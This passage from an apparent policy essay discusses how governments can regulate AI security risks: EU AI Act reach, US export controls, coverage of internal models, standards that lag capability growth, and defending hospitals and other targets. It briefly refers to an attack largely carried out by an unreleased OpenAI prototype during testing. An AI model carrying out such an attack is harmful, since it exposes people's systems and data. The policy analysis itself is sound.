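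A government can regulate many foreign companies without a treaty, because they want to sell in its market. The EU AI Act covers providers wherever they are based if they place a system or model on the EU market, as Slaughter and May (2026) explain. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines even count uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market. The EU can therefore fine the developer of an open-weight model, though it cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

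Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Whether they do depends largely on the cost of making two versions. Apple put USB-C ports in its new iPhones everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU law that required them only in Europe. When another EU law made Apple accept rival app stores in 2024, it changed the software only for European users.

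A developer normally trains a model once for all its markets, so a rule in one market about training, or about how to isolate a test, is likely to change its practice everywhere. But the developer can easily vary filters, permissions and approval steps from country to country, so European rules on agents' permissions may do little for users elsewhere.

There is little evidence yet of a Brussels effect in AI security. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that EU guidance suggests staged access and vetted users, and that Anthropic, which has signed the Code of Practice, released Mythos in this way. But Anthropic also had its own security reasons for doing so. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the EU's AI Office has sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, and advises Chinese companies to build compliance into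 training and testing before they are forced to. This advice is a sign of EU influence, but it does not show that companies have changed their behaviour.

A company can also decide that serving a market isn't worth the effort. In 2024, Meta published the weights of some image-processing Llama models under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU.

A US order in June 2026 showed both the reach and the limits of one country's rules. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* recounts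 that, at almost the same time, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released highly capable open-weight models, which the order did not cover. The US government later removed the controls.

Customers can switch to Chinese models if a rule makes American ones unavailable. Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, up from under 2% in late 2024, according to an article in Lawfare. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models, and its customers are probably unusually willing to switch, so the share across all users may be much lower.

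Governments also disagree about how tightly to regulate AI. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Australia has backed 18 AI safety recommendations following the incident. The United States, by contrast, has called at the G20 for a hands-off approach. Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer might leave rather than meet a requirement unique to Australia. Australia would probably have more influence if it adopted duties that developers already face in Europe or California, because complying would then cost them little extra.

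Schneier is probably right that a global agreement is out of reach for now. However, the largest closed models come from companies with customers and assets in many countries, and those companies have a lot to lose by ignoring a big market's rules. His argument is much stronger for open-weight models, since a developer with no business in Europe can publish one and largely ignore a fine.

### Models that never leave the company

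A prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the July attack, so the attack is the obvious case for Toh's view that safeguards must cover internal use. The US review scheme would have missed the prototype because only a planned release triggers a review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls.

The EU AI Act may cover more than its research exemption suggests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as applying only until a model is deployed, even if that deployment is inside the company. On this reading, a developer could train and test a prototype under the exemption, but the exemption would end once its own staff started using the model in their work. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes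 that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore probably be covered. One that used it to write essential code for a product on sale in Europe might be. Coverage is least clear for a model that helps design its successor, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the question especially important for that use. The prototype in the July attack was taking a test, which is the use most likely to be exempt.

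Some American state laws apply before a model is deployed. Huxiu notes that California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for both training and retraining, and that the new Illinois law explicitly mentions development. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ for the original training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings the model under the law, whether or not the company sells it. But most disclosure duties still depend on deployment. The states cover internal use mainly through risk assessments and, in Illinois, yearly outside audits, which would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts three days.

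Lawmakers could instead require developers to isolate and monitor dangerous activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off. The requirements would apply whether or not the company planned to sell the model, and even if it called the work research. They would have to be modest, because companies need to run these tests and strict requirements might lead them to run fewer.

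Rules for AI models that aren't for sale are harder to enforce than rules for consumer products. NHTSA can buy a car and crash-test it, but inspecting such a model would require access to the company's records and test systems. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and calls for compulsory incident reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

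### Rules that take years to write

Even a rule with the right scope can arrive too late. In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that pace continues, the length grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m/3.6)

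| Time | What takes this long | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The EU's draft cybersecurity standard for AI, from the start of public comment to planned publication | About 5 times |
| 12 months | NIST's deadline for agent standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act | About 10 times |
| 44 months | The same EU standard, from the Commission's request in May 2023 to planned publication | More than 4,000 times |

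The figure for 44 months is a warning about future standards, because progress was slower during much of that period. The pace may also change, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they are a reasonable guide to hacking but a poorer one to other risks. Still, a committee that takes a year to agree on a test will be writing it for models that are no longer the best available.

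Some rules stay effective much longer than others. A payment limit enforced by ordinary software should still constrain a model released in 2028, while a list of known attacks or a threshold for a model's test score can be out of date within months.

Lawmakers can set a lasting goal in law, such as that an agent must not send private data to anyone its user has not approved, and name a body to write the details, including which attacks a tester must try and how much effort to spend on them. That body publishes the details as a dated standard, which it can revise without a new vote in the legislature. Companies that follow the current version are presumed to comply with the law, as they are under the AI Act's harmonised standards.

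Revising the standard regularly gives companies less legal certainty. A company's agent could comply in January and fail in July although the company had changed nothing. Regulators can reduce this problem by giving notice of each revision, but the old version then stays in force longer. If they revise the standard every six months and give companies three months to adapt, a version can be nine months old before the next one replaces it, and task length would have grown almost sixfold by then. Short notice would be hardest for small companies, which have fewer staff to follow the revisions.

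Vague or secret details make the uncertainty worse. Ramkumar reports that under the US review scheme, companies and officials might disagree about which models have "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. Leicht adds that the administration refused to publish the framework. Developers then have to guess what officials want, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. The June export order was fast, but it gave Anthropic's customers no time to prepare.

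It would be better for the regulator to publish every version of the standard, revise it on a fixed calendar and judge a product by the version in force when it was sold or last updated. The regulator would need an exception for serious dangers, or old agents could stay on the market with known weaknesses. It would also have to keep the companies it regulates from writing the standard alone. Those companies have most of the expertise, so the regulator would need to pay for some expertise of its own.

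### Defending likely targets

No rule on developers will stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Protection then has to come from the people the criminal might attack. Many of their defences work regardless of who made the model or when.

Rescorla gives priority to software in critical systems such as hospitals, transport, power and water, and to widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. The organisations responsible often have little money for security, so Rescorla wants governments to identify the most important systems, coordinate the work and help pay for it.

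Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare, and AISI considers this one reason to measure it. Uren reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. Suppose a hospital's software supplier needs six months to find and repair the flaws a new closed model can find. If the lag is eight months, the supplier finishes two months before an open-weight model can find the same flaws, but if the lag is five months, patients' records are exposed for a month. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos, which may have kept the model from some attackers but also shortened those companies' head start.

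The lag protects less against experts, who can find some of the same flaws with older models. Repairs can also help attackers, because open-source projects often publish a repair before it reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Organisations therefore have to install updates faster. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has considered cutting the usual deadline for government systems from three weeks to as little as three days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

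Uren supports faster repairs but thinks organisations will gain more from security basics that limit the harm from any flaw, including undiscovered ones. This seems right, since so many known flaws remain unrepaired. A hospital can keep its medical devices on a separate network, give each employee access only to the records they need, and store backups where an intruder cannot delete them. A better model may help a criminal get into one computer, but these measures make it much harder to reach the rest of the hospital's systems from there.

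In the longer term, AI could help remove whole classes of flaws. Engineers can use it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent most memory errors. Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most software. Rescorla mentions Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, whose developers used an Anthropic model to move it to one of these languages in less than two weeks. He is unsure how much security this adds, because nobody can carefully review so much new code in so little time. Proofs like those in Anthropic's October project could supply some of the missing assurance.

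Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, calls this overstated in The Next Web's article, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The objection is fair for a hospital working alone, but its suppliers can repair the software for all their customers at once, and a national agency can watch for new attacks and warn every hospital the same day. Separate networks and safe backups do not need to change each time the gang changes its tactics, but many hospitals will not be able to afford to install them without public money.
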